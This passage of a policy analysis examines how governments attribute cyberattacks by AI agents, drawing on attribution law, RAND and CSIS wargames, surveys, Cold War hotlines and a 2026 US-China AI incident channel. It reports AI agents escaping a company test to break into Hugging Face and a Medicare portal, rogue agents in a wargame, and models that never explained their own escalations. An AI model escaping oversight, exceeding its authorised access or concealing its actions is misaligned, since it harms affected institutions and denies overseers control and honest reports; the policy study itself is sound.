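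Under Article 4, the conduct of a state's organs, such as its army and ministries, is the conduct of the state. Under Article 8, the conduct of private parties counts as the state's only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. OpenAI is a private company, and nothing suggests that the US government sent the company's agent to the Medicare site, so the break-in was not an act of the United States under either article.

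*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) describes the strict "effective control" standard that the International Court of Justice set in a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua. A state can finance, organise and equip a group, and even select its targets, without becoming responsible under this standard for everything the group does. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later applied a looser test of "overall control", but the International Law Commission preferred the strict one. So even if the Pentagon had paid for an agent, the agent's escape during the company's own test would probably not count as an act of the United States.

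If the Pentagon ran the agent itself, Article 4 would apply. Nayak and colleagues argue that it makes no difference whether a person or a machine chose the action. An American military agent that went beyond a test and broke into a Chinese ministry's systems could therefore make the United States legally responsible, even if no American had wanted the break-in. They propose a treaty with an exception for a state that can show that it had adequate control over the system at deployment and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. This could excuse some misaligned actions, but the state asking to be excused would hold most of the evidence.

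The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), an influential but non-binding study by legal experts, applies these rules to cyber operations. Rule 15 attributes operations by a state's organs to that state. As *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak et al., 2026) points out, the manual also cautions that tracing an operation to government computers is usually not enough to attribute it to that government. This caution applies even more strongly to the rented servers in Belmark.

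A state might also be at fault for failing to stop a private attack. Under the manual's duty of due diligence, a state that knows its territory is being used for a seriously harmful cyber operation must take feasible steps to end it. France and Germany accept such a duty, while the United States and Britain have said it is not yet established as binding law for cyberspace. Even if it is binding, it would be hard to apply to the Medicare case, because the harm was small and OpenAI itself did not know about the break-in until August. The duty would matter more if the US government knew that an agent was still attacking a foreign hospital and did nothing.

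Malik and colleagues divide attribution into three questions. Technical attribution means establishing whose system acted, operational attribution means establishing who deployed it, and command attribution means establishing who was in charge and knew, or should have known, what it would do. Answering one does not settle the others. Their framework is meant for states' own cyber weapons, but the same questions are useful for a private company's agent. In the Medicare case, the system was OpenAI's, its researchers had started the test, and no one had ordered the break-in. An investigator who kept these questions apart would be less likely to infer from an American computer that the US government had ordered the break-in.

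However, the second and third questions are hard for outsiders to answer. When Malik and colleagues applied the framework to three operations widely attributed to states, including Stuxnet, public evidence did not establish who had deployed or commanded any of them. A government that insisted on all three answers before retaliating might never retaliate, even against a guilty state. It could reserve that standard for force and accept weaker evidence for a protest or sanctions, which are easier to withdraw if a company later admits that the agent was its own.

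## RAND's exercise on a cyberattack by unidentified AI agents

Governments have little experience of deciding how to respond to a deadly cyberattack when they don't know who carried it out, so researchers have asked people to act out the decision. The exercise closest to Arvia's blackout is "Robot Insurgency", which RAND ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025.

In each two-hour run, between 11 and 14 people played the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The mix varied from one official among 12 players in the third group to all officials in the fourth.

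### The first phase: 26 dead and no culprit

At the start of the exercise, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the computers that control water and power supplies across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world, but nobody knows who is responsible.

All four groups discussed the likely culprit, and one of their main questions was whether China was involved. RAND doesn't say how many players suspected China or whether any group recommended striking it. It does describe what they wanted to do in each case:

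- **If China did it**, the players considered the attack an act of war. They wanted a forceful response that would also head off Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- **If terrorists did it**, they might need a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- **If a rogue AI did it**, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop it spreading.

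The players recognised that they could hardly mobilise against China while also seeking its close cooperation. Wrongly blaming China would therefore do harm even if the United States never attacked. An innocent China would see American forces gathering near Taiwan for no reason it could understand, and might prepare for war. The United States would also have alienated the government whose help it needed most.

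The players also worried about further attacks. They said that uncertainty about what might come next would push them towards more aggressive responses.

The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and prepare to disable dangerous robots. These would let a president act visibly without accusing anyone. But in every run the players doubted that the government could shut down so many privately owned systems, and they didn't know which ones were most at risk.

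They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis. This is reasonable, but a state that had no part in the cyberattack could mistake a deterrent move for preparation to attack it.

### The second phase: rogue AI agents

A week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

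All four groups wanted to fight back but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All four also said international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They thought a back channel to Beijing before such a crisis would help, so that both sides were already familiar with the threat.

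A call to Beijing could also have been useful in the first phase. Similar attacks were happening around the world, so China might have been a victim too, and combining the two countries' evidence might have pointed to a common culprit. But China could have claimed to be a victim even if it was responsible, so American investigators would have needed to examine its evidence.

Players in the exercise learn the truth after a week, whatever they do. By comparison, OpenAI took about nine days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and 54 days to discover the Medicare break-in. RAND also wrote both phases in advance, so if a group had chosen to attack China in the first phase, nobody would have played out the Chinese response. People who had come to an exercise about advanced AI were probably quicker to suspect an AI than officials would be in a real emergency.

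The exercise is therefore good evidence that attribution changes what experienced people want to do, but it provides little evidence of how often they would act on a mistaken attribution. RAND published the results in October 2025 and presents them as an initial view of the problems policymakers might face.

### What the players wanted before a real crisis

RAND treats the players' requests as possible areas for investment. The most relevant request is for the ability to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, trace its origin or owner, and establish whether an attack was deliberate or accidental. The players noted that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies, so the government might need to partner with AI developers. They also wanted secure communications, backups for critical infrastructure, and plans for bringing other countries together quickly.

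RAND says it may give players a way to attribute the attack rapidly in future runs. If everything else stayed the same, this would show whether faster attribution changes players' decisions. The four runs so far can't show that, because every group started without knowing who was behind the attack.

Governments and developers would also need to agree on what counts as an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that developers write and practise escalation procedures, and that governments consider mandatory reporting. OpenAI's staff had treated the Medicare break-in as a technical problem. If a threshold had been agreed in advance, the news might have gone to the prime minister's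 office instead of a public mailbox.

### Three deadly cyberattacks on American soil

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used a similar format but named a suspect in each scenario. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, 2025) describes three wargames in which experts from government, industry and research played cabinet-level officials.

| Suspect | Target | Deaths | Evidence against the suspect |
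|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | The power grid, in midwinter | A few, indirectly | Very weak: security companies disagree and the intelligence agencies have not reached a view |
| China | A water plant in Chicago, during a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan | Some, with thousands of people poisoned | Weak |
| Iran | The Hoover Dam | Thousands | Strong |

Players responded more slowly and tentatively the more they doubted who was responsible. In the Russian game, some were ready to accuse Moscow before the evidence was conclusive, and one said, "We should be willing to jump the gun." Others wanted to wait, partly because they couldn't see how to justify force to America's allies. In the Iranian game, the players immediately called for military strikes. They used the word "kinetic", meaning physical force, 20 times, compared with six times in the Chinese game and twice in the Russian one.

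This fits the threshold rule, under which a leader needs more certainty when a mistaken strike would have worse consequences. But the games can't show how much of the restraint came from doubt, because the Iranian attack had the strongest evidence and also killed by far the most people, and Iran was the weakest of the three opponents. Harding acknowledges the problem and says the team would like to run more games that separate these factors.

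The Chinese game is the most worrying for a country like Belmark. The evidence was weak, and one player argued that it was too early to respond, but the crisis over Taiwan seemed to reduce doubts about who was responsible. A third party that attacked Chicago during such a crisis might not need to forge much evidence. The game gives some support to the Modern War Institute's argument that leaders take less care over attribution in a crisis, though it is only one game.

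Some of the delay was practical. The players in charge of cyber operations said they had no response against Russian infrastructure ready and would probably need weeks to prepare one. That would give investigators time to correct a mistake, but it would do less to restrain a president who was willing to use missiles instead.

When asked, most players in all three games said the attacker's intent didn't matter. One in the Iranian game said, "We have to deal with results, so I care less about their intent." If real leaders felt this way, an accused government might gain little by proving that it hadn't meant to hurt anyone. But these players were thinking about a state that had chosen to attack. A government has a better defence if its only connection to the incident is that a private company's agent escaped, and RAND's players did want to know whether an attack was an accident.

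In each CSIS scenario, the suspected state was responsible. The player who wanted to act early would therefore have been right about Russia, and no group had to face the consequences of punishing the wrong country.

### Wargames with comparison groups

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a game with 580 players, enough to compare groups under different conditions. The players formed 115 teams, and each team led a nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour took over a disputed region. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

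The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that could probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons. Other teams learned that the neighbour had such a weapon to use against them. The remaining teams were in both situations or neither.

| The team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
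| Has the cyber weapon | 41% | 21% |
| Has the weapon and is vulnerable to one | 38% | 11% |
| Is vulnerable only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

On the teams that were vulnerable but had no cyber weapon, 60% of players said in the first scenario that their vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48% said so in the second. Many strategists had expected vulnerable states to strike first, before they lost the ability to strike. The teams with the cyber weapon took more risks because they were confident it would work, although the researchers had described it in equally uncertain terms.

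If the researchers divided the teams evenly, each row covers at most about 29 teams. With so few teams, the difference in nuclear alerts could easily be due to chance, but the difference in nuclear use is harder to explain that way. The zeros are also uncertain, because the true rate could still be about 5% if none of 58 teams uses nuclear weapons.

These players always knew who their enemy was, and their doubts were about whether their own weapons would work. The result therefore supports only by analogy the idea that doubt about who attacked leads to restraint.

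Some of the vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by giving launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or even to automated systems. One team told its commanders to launch after either a nuclear attack or a successful cyberattack on the nuclear command system. Under that order, an AI agent that got into the command network by accident and disabled it could start a nuclear war before anyone tried to find out whose agent it was.

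Schneider (2026) has since argued that complex networks, and networks that entangle different functions, make inadvertent escalation or accidental nuclear use more likely. An intruder, human or AI, might disturb a nuclear system while trying to reach something else.

Although the players were restrained about nuclear weapons, 40% of the teams' plans in the first scenario included cyberattacks on military targets and 30% included cyberattacks on civilian ones. Many players considered hacking less escalatory than other options, partly because the victim might not be able to trace it. A government that was only fairly sure of the culprit might reason the same way, and a response it considered cautious could cut off an innocent country's electricity.

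### How certain the public wants to be

Public opinion could push a leader to retaliate early. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* tested how much certainty 2,025 Americans wanted before they would support retaliation. A typical question, according to Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), described two possible attacks on the United States. Intelligence sources might be 70% certain that China was responsible for one and 40% certain that Britain was responsible for the other. Each option also included a form of retaliation and a chance of escalation, and respondents chose the option they preferred.

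Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, but the effect depended on the suspect and on the respondent's political party. The drop was larger when the suspect was an ally than when it was a rival.

Respondents who treated an ally more leniently than a rival at the same level of certainty were applying a different standard. People have good reason to suspect a rival sooner, because a rival is more likely to attack, but the researchers had told respondents how certain the intelligence was, and that figure should already have reflected the rivalry. Some respondents may have thought that punishing a rival would do more to prevent future attacks. Whatever the reason, weak evidence would be more likely to lead to punishment for Belmark than for a friendly country.

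Another survey experiment, Sukin's *Responding to uncertainty* (2023), varied the type of attack, its effects, and the certainty and speed of attribution. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the attack, and depended most on how covert it was, meaning how certain and how quick the attribution was.

This seems to conflict with the CSIS games, where the deadliest attack brought by far the strongest response. One explanation is that survey respondents only have to say whether they support retaliation, while players have to choose a form of it and defend the choice to others. Real governments have also often avoided escalating after cyberattacks, so public support for retaliation doesn't determine what leaders do.

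When an autonomous system causes an accident, the public also has to decide whether to believe it was an accident. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments on a representative sample of Americans. The experiments varied how much autonomy a weapon had and measured, among other things, how much people blamed the drone operators when a mistake killed civilians. This helps explain how people assign blame once they accept that there was a mistake, but Arvia's public would first have to believe a foreign company or rival government that said its AI had acted on its own.

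A 2026 study, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, notes that earlier experiments on public support for these weapons relied almost entirely on American respondents, often with terrorists as the target. Those experiments are a poor guide to how people in China would react if an American AI agent shut down a Chinese hospital.

### AI advice when the facts are unclear

Leaders and their staff may also ask an AI system what happened. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how three language models handle unexplained escalation. The models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told about the accident.

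As described earlier, the models treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate and never explained their own. One model considered whether an opponent's inconsistent behaviour showed deception or poor impulse control, and concluded that "we should assume the former". An adviser that reasons this way could be dangerous after an ambiguous attack, because it would treat a lack of evidence as a sign of hostility.

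Time pressure also changed how the models played. GPT-5.2 was often passive and lost every game without a deadline, but with a deadline it became much more aggressive and won 75% of its games. A similar model might give more aggressive advice on the same evidence if an official told it that the president had to respond by evening.

But the study covers only 21 games, and the models made the decisions themselves rather than advising a person who could disagree. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls it sweeping to conclude that AI in military decision systems will necessarily create dangerous new paths to escalation. The narrower lesson is that officials should test how a model explains an ambiguous attack before they rely on it in a crisis. They could give it cases known to have been accidents and see how often it suggests an accident.

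The effect of bad advice depends on how readily people accept it. Resnick Samotin (2026) distinguishes between relying too much on an algorithm's recommendations and distrusting them too soon, and notes that there is still little evidence on how militaries actually use AI. After the blackout, an official in Arvia who relied too much on an algorithm might accept a false accusation against Belmark, while one who distrusted it too soon might dismiss a correct warning that the cause was an accident.

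Uncertainty about a rival's AI may matter less than some strategists fear. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised crisis games held in early 2023, whose players had at least ten years' experience in national security. The organisers varied what players knew about a rival great power's use of AI, which had no observable effect on the players' strategies. But the games took place more than three years before the attack on Hugging Face, when few players would have considered that a rival's AI might attack without its government's knowledge.

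## Crisis hotlines and incident agreements before AI

Players in RAND's game wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before a crisis began. Washington has had a crisis line to Moscow since 1963 and one to Beijing since 1998. The history of these lines shows when a rival's message changes what a government does and when calls go unanswered, though nobody designed them for AI incidents.

### The hotline of 1963

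Eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link between their leaders. The link carried written messages and was never a red telephone. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, teleprinters in the Pentagon and the Kremlin printed the messages, and each government wrote in its own language. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup.

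*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) explains that the hotline's designers chose text because a leader on the telephone might lose his temper, phrase something badly or be translated hastily. Text was not much slower in practice. On the evening of 6 June 1967, a Soviet message took three minutes to reach Washington and the American reply took five minutes to reach Moscow, according to the times in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*. The whole exchange lasted 2 hours and 21 minutes, so all but eight minutes went on translating, discussing, drafting and preparing the reply.

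Operators have tested the hotline between Washington and Moscow every hour since 1963, according to *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013). But when the first crisis message arrived in 1967, defence secretary Robert McNamara apparently did not know that the American terminal was in the Pentagon. He then had the line extended to the White House, according to *Hot Line* (The Liberty Incident).

### The false accusation of June 1967

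That crisis was the Six-Day War, which began on 5 June 1967 when Israel attacked Egypt, a Soviet ally. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 hotline messages before the war ended.

Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, claimed that American aircraft had joined the Israeli attack, and the Soviet media repeated the charge. If Moscow had believed him, a third party's accusation could have drawn the superpowers into the war. On 6 June, President Johnson objected over the hotline and told Kosygin, "you know where our carriers are". He had kept the American fleet well away from the fighting. The Soviet government checked with its own naval crews in the Mediterranean, who reported that no American planes had taken part. The Soviet media then dropped the charge.

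The denial worked because the Soviets could check it without trusting the Americans. The episode was also an easy test, since Kosygin had never believed Nasser. Kosygin didn't tell President Johnson what the ships had reported, so American diplomats went on rebutting the charge. The hotline also could not reach the Arab public. Mobs attacked American embassies, and seven Arab countries broke off relations with Washington.

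### An unknown attacker off the Egyptian coast

On 8 June, aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the American ship USS *Liberty* near Egypt, killing 34 people. The first report reached the Pentagon at 9:11 am Washington time, according to Brigadier General Gettys's *Memorandum for the Record*. The American fleet declared the attackers hostile before it knew who they were. It sent armed aircraft with permission to destroy the attackers if necessary, according to Martin's *Telegram From the Commander of the Sixth Fleet*.

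Those aircraft were heading towards Egypt, and Moscow could easily have mistaken them for an attack on its ally. At 10:15 an American official telephoned the Soviet embassy to explain why they were flying. At 10:45 the Pentagon received a message from Tel Aviv in which Israel apologised for attacking the ship by mistake. President Johnson passed this on over the hotline at 11:17, and about an hour later Kosygin replied that he had told Nasser.

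The correction time was about an hour and a half from the first report, because the culprit quickly admitted what it had done. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, told the Israeli ambassador that this speed may have avoided "very serious consequences". The hotline helped the Americans explain what their own aircraft were doing, but it did not help identify the attacker. They made their first call to the Soviet embassy before they knew who the attacker was. Arvia's government could likewise have told Belmark on the first evening why it was putting forces on alert, without saying who had cut the power.

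President Johnson said in his message that the aircraft were only going to investigate. He did not mention that their original orders allowed them to use force, although the fleet had recalled the strike at 10:40. Kosygin had no quick way to check the pilots' orders.

Two days later, Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting. The Americans replied calmly that Israel had accepted a ceasefire, and the crisis passed after six messages in little more than three hours. A Soviet intelligence officer had arranged a lunch to sound out an American official on how Washington would respond if the Soviets intervened, but it came too late to matter. Simon and Simon conclude that a fast line can deprive leaders of information that arrives through slower channels. They also note that the Soviets did not use the hotline in the three weeks before the war, when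 it might have helped prevent the fighting.

### Routine channels for ships, missiles and malware

The hotline was for emergencies, but navies needed a way to deal with smaller incidents. During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other, and some collided. The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 required captains to keep clear of each other's formations and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at passing ships. Captains used agreed signals to announce their manoeuvres. If an incident happened anyway, the navies exchanged information through the naval attachés at their embassies, and officers met every year to review complaints.

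An agreement like this prevents some misunderstandings before either side has to send an urgent message. It also gives each side a record of how the other explains its accidents. But the two navies could see and identify each other's ships, so complaints rarely began with a dispute over who was responsible.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened the following April. The American centre is in the State Department and is staffed around the clock by diplomats, civil servants and technicians. Its Russian counterpart belongs to the defence ministry. The centres exchange notices that treaties require, for example about inspections and military exercises, so staff don't have to judge whether an event is serious enough to justify a message. The centres have used encrypted email since 1995, with a separate chat line for the operators,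 according to *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016).

The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents also sets out when each side must report, but it doesn't cover most cyber incidents. In June 2013, the United States and Russia therefore agreed to exchange technical information about malware and other threats that appeared to come from the other's territory or that somebody might mistake for an attack. Their computer emergency teams would exchange this information regularly, and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would carry formal inquiries about particular incidents. The agreement also added a crisis telephone line between the White House cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

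In the best-known use of the cyber line, President Obama warned Moscow on 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, against interfering with the vote. According to NBC Philadelphia, the message said that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applies in cyberspace, and that the United States would hold Russia to it. One intelligence official called the message "muddled" because it did not specify any consequences. Russia's reply was non-committal.

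Officials said the Obama administration had never used the line before, The Independent reported. They may have meant only that the president had never used it. If nobody had, the two countries had sent no inquiries about intrusions through it in three years. James Stavridis, a former NATO commander, called using the line "a dramatic step", although technicians were supposed to use it regularly.

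The episode doesn't show whether the line could correct a misattribution, because Washington had already decided that Russia was hacking American political targets and wanted to deter it from doing more. A question to a government that may be innocent needs different wording from a warning to a suspected culprit, and a government that receives a warning has little reason to send back its server records.

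### Calls to Beijing

The American record with China is worse. The two countries set up a presidential telephone link in 1998 and agreed on a defence link in 2008. To use the defence link, one side requests a call and the other has 48 hours or longer to respond, although nothing prevents an immediate conversation, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*.

The table combines Fortune's examples with those of Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*.

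| Year | Incident | Chinese response to American contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | The United States bombs China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake | President Jiang Zemin refuses President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | A Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collide near Hainan | The foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
| 2009 | Chinese vessels surround an American surveillance ship | A call "just rang", and officials talk about 24 hours later |
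| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The ship acknowledges radio messages, then ignores them |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the House, visits Taiwan | The two top American defence officials cannot reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | The defence minister declines the call |

After the balloon incident, China's defence ministry said that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. The equipment was working, and David Sedney, who negotiated the defence link for the Pentagon, said that Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, he said, they promised to call back once their leaders were ready, but then did not.

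The link did work in the autumn of 2020, when Beijing feared that President Trump might start a military crisis before the election. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, used it to reassure his Chinese counterpart. The Pentagon had already learned from unofficial meetings between Chinese and American experts that Beijing was worried. Freeman and McFarland suggest that China welcomed this call because it thought an American attack might be imminent.

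This is mildly encouraging for a case of mistaken blame. A government that expects to be attacked for something it did not do has a strong reason to answer the phone. Beijing might be much less willing to talk if an American AI agent had just damaged a Chinese ministry's network, because Washington would be calling to explain itself, as it was after the Belgrade bombing and the shooting down of the balloon.

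The two militaries also have a maritime consultation agreement, signed in January 1998, under which officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They have met fairly regularly, with interruptions. China cancelled the talks after Pelosi's visit in 2022, and they resumed in 2024. Because the meetings are scheduled, nobody has to decide during an emergency whether to accept a call, but the officers review an incident months after it happens.

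### The objection about seat belts

Many Chinese strategists compare hotlines to seat belts for speeders. They think American ships and aircraft create the danger by operating close to China, and that a reliable way to defuse incidents would encourage Washington to take more risks. They also think rules of conduct would imply that the American operations were legitimate. Beijing would rather address what it considers the root cause, Washington's attitude to China's political system and core interests.

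China has other reasons for its reluctance. Some Chinese strategists see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, and quick reassurance would waste that chance. Officers below the top leadership have little authority to speak for China, and an officer who talks to Americans without clearance risks being suspected of foreign influence.

Americans usually reply that a collision or a false report can lead to fighting no matter who is at fault, so both sides need a way to talk. Ely Ratner, then a senior Pentagon official, accused China of opening and closing channels only to show whether it was pleased with Washington. Freeman and McFarland accept that Beijing will probably keep ignoring emergency calls. They argue for modest arrangements that might survive a crisis, such as quiet regular meetings and a long-serving American coordinator whom Chinese officials would know.

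The seat-belt objection is logically sound, but it is right only if a hotline encourages enough extra risk-taking to outweigh its benefits. Suppose a hotline halves the chance that an incident leads to war. It would then make war more likely only if the United States responded by causing more than twice as many incidents. China's record of ignoring calls might discourage American risk-taking, but a patrol that Washington considers lawful and important will probably go ahead with or without a hotline.

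A crisis hotline could encourage companies to test powerful AI agents carelessly, in the belief that a quick apology will settle any damage. China and the United States both have companies that could do this, so each country would be at risk from the other's carelessness. A hotline would encourage less carelessness if companies still had to pay for the harm after their governments had explained the accident.

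### Testing the design advice

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, draws lessons from nuclear, cyber and public health channels. It recommends routine use, staff with technical knowledge and civilian hosts. Others recommend written messages. The historical record only partly supports each of these recommendations.

Routine use keeps equipment working and staff in practice. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers are used routinely, but the 2013 cyber line apparently was not. However, the leaders' hotline worked in 1967 even though it had carried little more than tests and greetings for four years. Routine use also cannot make leaders want to talk. The Chinese officials who answered routine calls would not discuss anything sensitive.

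Written messages suit AI incidents because an address or a line from a log is easier to send than to read aloud. Christian Ruhl, an expert on global risks, has suggested a text line to Beijing on which an official could acknowledge a message without formally replying. This might get around the rule against officers speaking for China, and Washington would at least know somebody had read its message. Leaders dealing with a stray missile have too little time for this, but investigators of a blackout have days.

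Technical staff can recognise what a log means and ask for the missing part of it, but they may also fail to pass a warning on promptly. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal reached technicians, who checked whether the flaw was real, and the warning took about eight more days to reach the prime minister's office. An incident channel therefore needs a rule about when its staff must alert someone more senior.

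Karson and Koh prefer civilian hosts because governments often suspend military contacts to show displeasure. But in 1999 and 2001, China's president and foreign ministry, both civilian, did not respond quickly when the Americans tried to reach them. The Soviet and American navies kept meeting during some of the worst years of the Cold War. Whether both governments value the exchange seems to matter more than which ministry hosts it.

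### What makes a denial believable

A state can use a hotline to deny responsibility for an incident as easily as to admit it, so the hotline helps only if the receiving state can check the message or has another reason to believe it.

Suppose Arvia thinks there is an 80% chance that Belmark cut its power, and will retaliate if the figure stays above 75%. An innocent Belmark would certainly deny it, and a guilty one would deny it 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a denial lowers the probability of guilt only to 79%, so Arvia still retaliates. Suppose instead that Belmark offers to open the rented servers to Arvia's investigators, which it would do 70% of the time if innocent but only 20% of the time if guilty. The offer alone lowers the probability from 80% to 53%, before anyone has looked at the servers.

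An accused state may forge the evidence it hands over, so evidence the accuser can collect itself is better. In 1967, the Soviets had ships near the American fleet and could observe it directly. Few governments have comparable access to a foreign AI company.

If Beijing called about damage caused by an American AI agent, Washington might sincerely deny it because the developer had not yet noticed the incident. A confession a week later would look like a cover story. An official who answers the call should say that he doesn't know yet, and ask for the time of the attack and the addresses involved so that companies can search their records.

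Confessions are easier to believe because they usually harm whoever makes them. Israel had no obvious reason to claim falsely that it had attacked an American ship. But if a company in Corland confessed to the blackout, Arvia might suspect that Belmark had paid it to take the blame. The company could address that suspicion by sending the exact commands its agent gave and the second each breaker opened, which Arvia's engineers could compare with their own unpublished records that evening.

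## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. It could carry the sort of message that would have helped Belmark, one that lists times and commands the receiving country can check against its own records. But the two governments have published almost nothing about how the channel would work.

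### From Beijing in May to Shenzhen in November

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent handles this diplomacy because it grew out of trade talks he leads. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" away from the most powerful AI models, according to Lawder (2026), *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He was talking about misuse, not accidents. China's foreign ministry announced a government dialogue on AI as a result of the summit, but Washington issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

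On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and made the more specific proposal that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a way of communicating rather than a treaty, and that the Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks. China's official account of the meeting listed AI among the subjects but didn't address the proposal.

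Five days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. It separately announced a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry described the channel almost identically but called the talks the "China-US AI Dialogue". Trump prefers the term "super intelligence", and the White House said both leaders had agreed to use it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The difference would matter only if someone later argued that accidents involving ordinary AI agents don't count because those agents are not super intelligences.

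The two governments also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, and repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not say whether the channel was working yet (VOA, *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*, 2026).

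Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that Xi had called for AI to stay under human control. Neither set of remarks, as quoted by Rediff (2026), mentioned the incident channel. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding would also do little about an agent that escapes from a company's test, because no military would have made a decision.

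The leaders' next opportunity to settle the details is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December (TASR, *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami*, 2026).

### What the two governments have left open

The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

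Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, for example from an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), would require a danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response.

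The choice of threshold matters a great deal. The table applies each threshold to two incidents: a quiet break-in like the one at Australia's Medicare portal, and the shutdown of a hospital network.

| Proposed threshold | Quiet break-in at a government website | Hospital network disabled |
|---|---|---|
| A national security event (Bessent) | Unclear | Probably |
| Unauthorised access by an agent (Triolo) | Yes | Yes |
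| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | No | Yes |
| Danger needing an urgent, large-scale response (Elmgren and Koh) | No | Probably |

A low threshold for reporting incidents would produce a lot of messages, since OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about incidents. But a high threshold could leave out quiet break-ins, which a victim may discover months later and blame on spies. The two governments could send each other a monthly list of minor intrusions and reserve urgent messages for incidents that cause harm. The list would also give the staff at each end regular work between emergencies.

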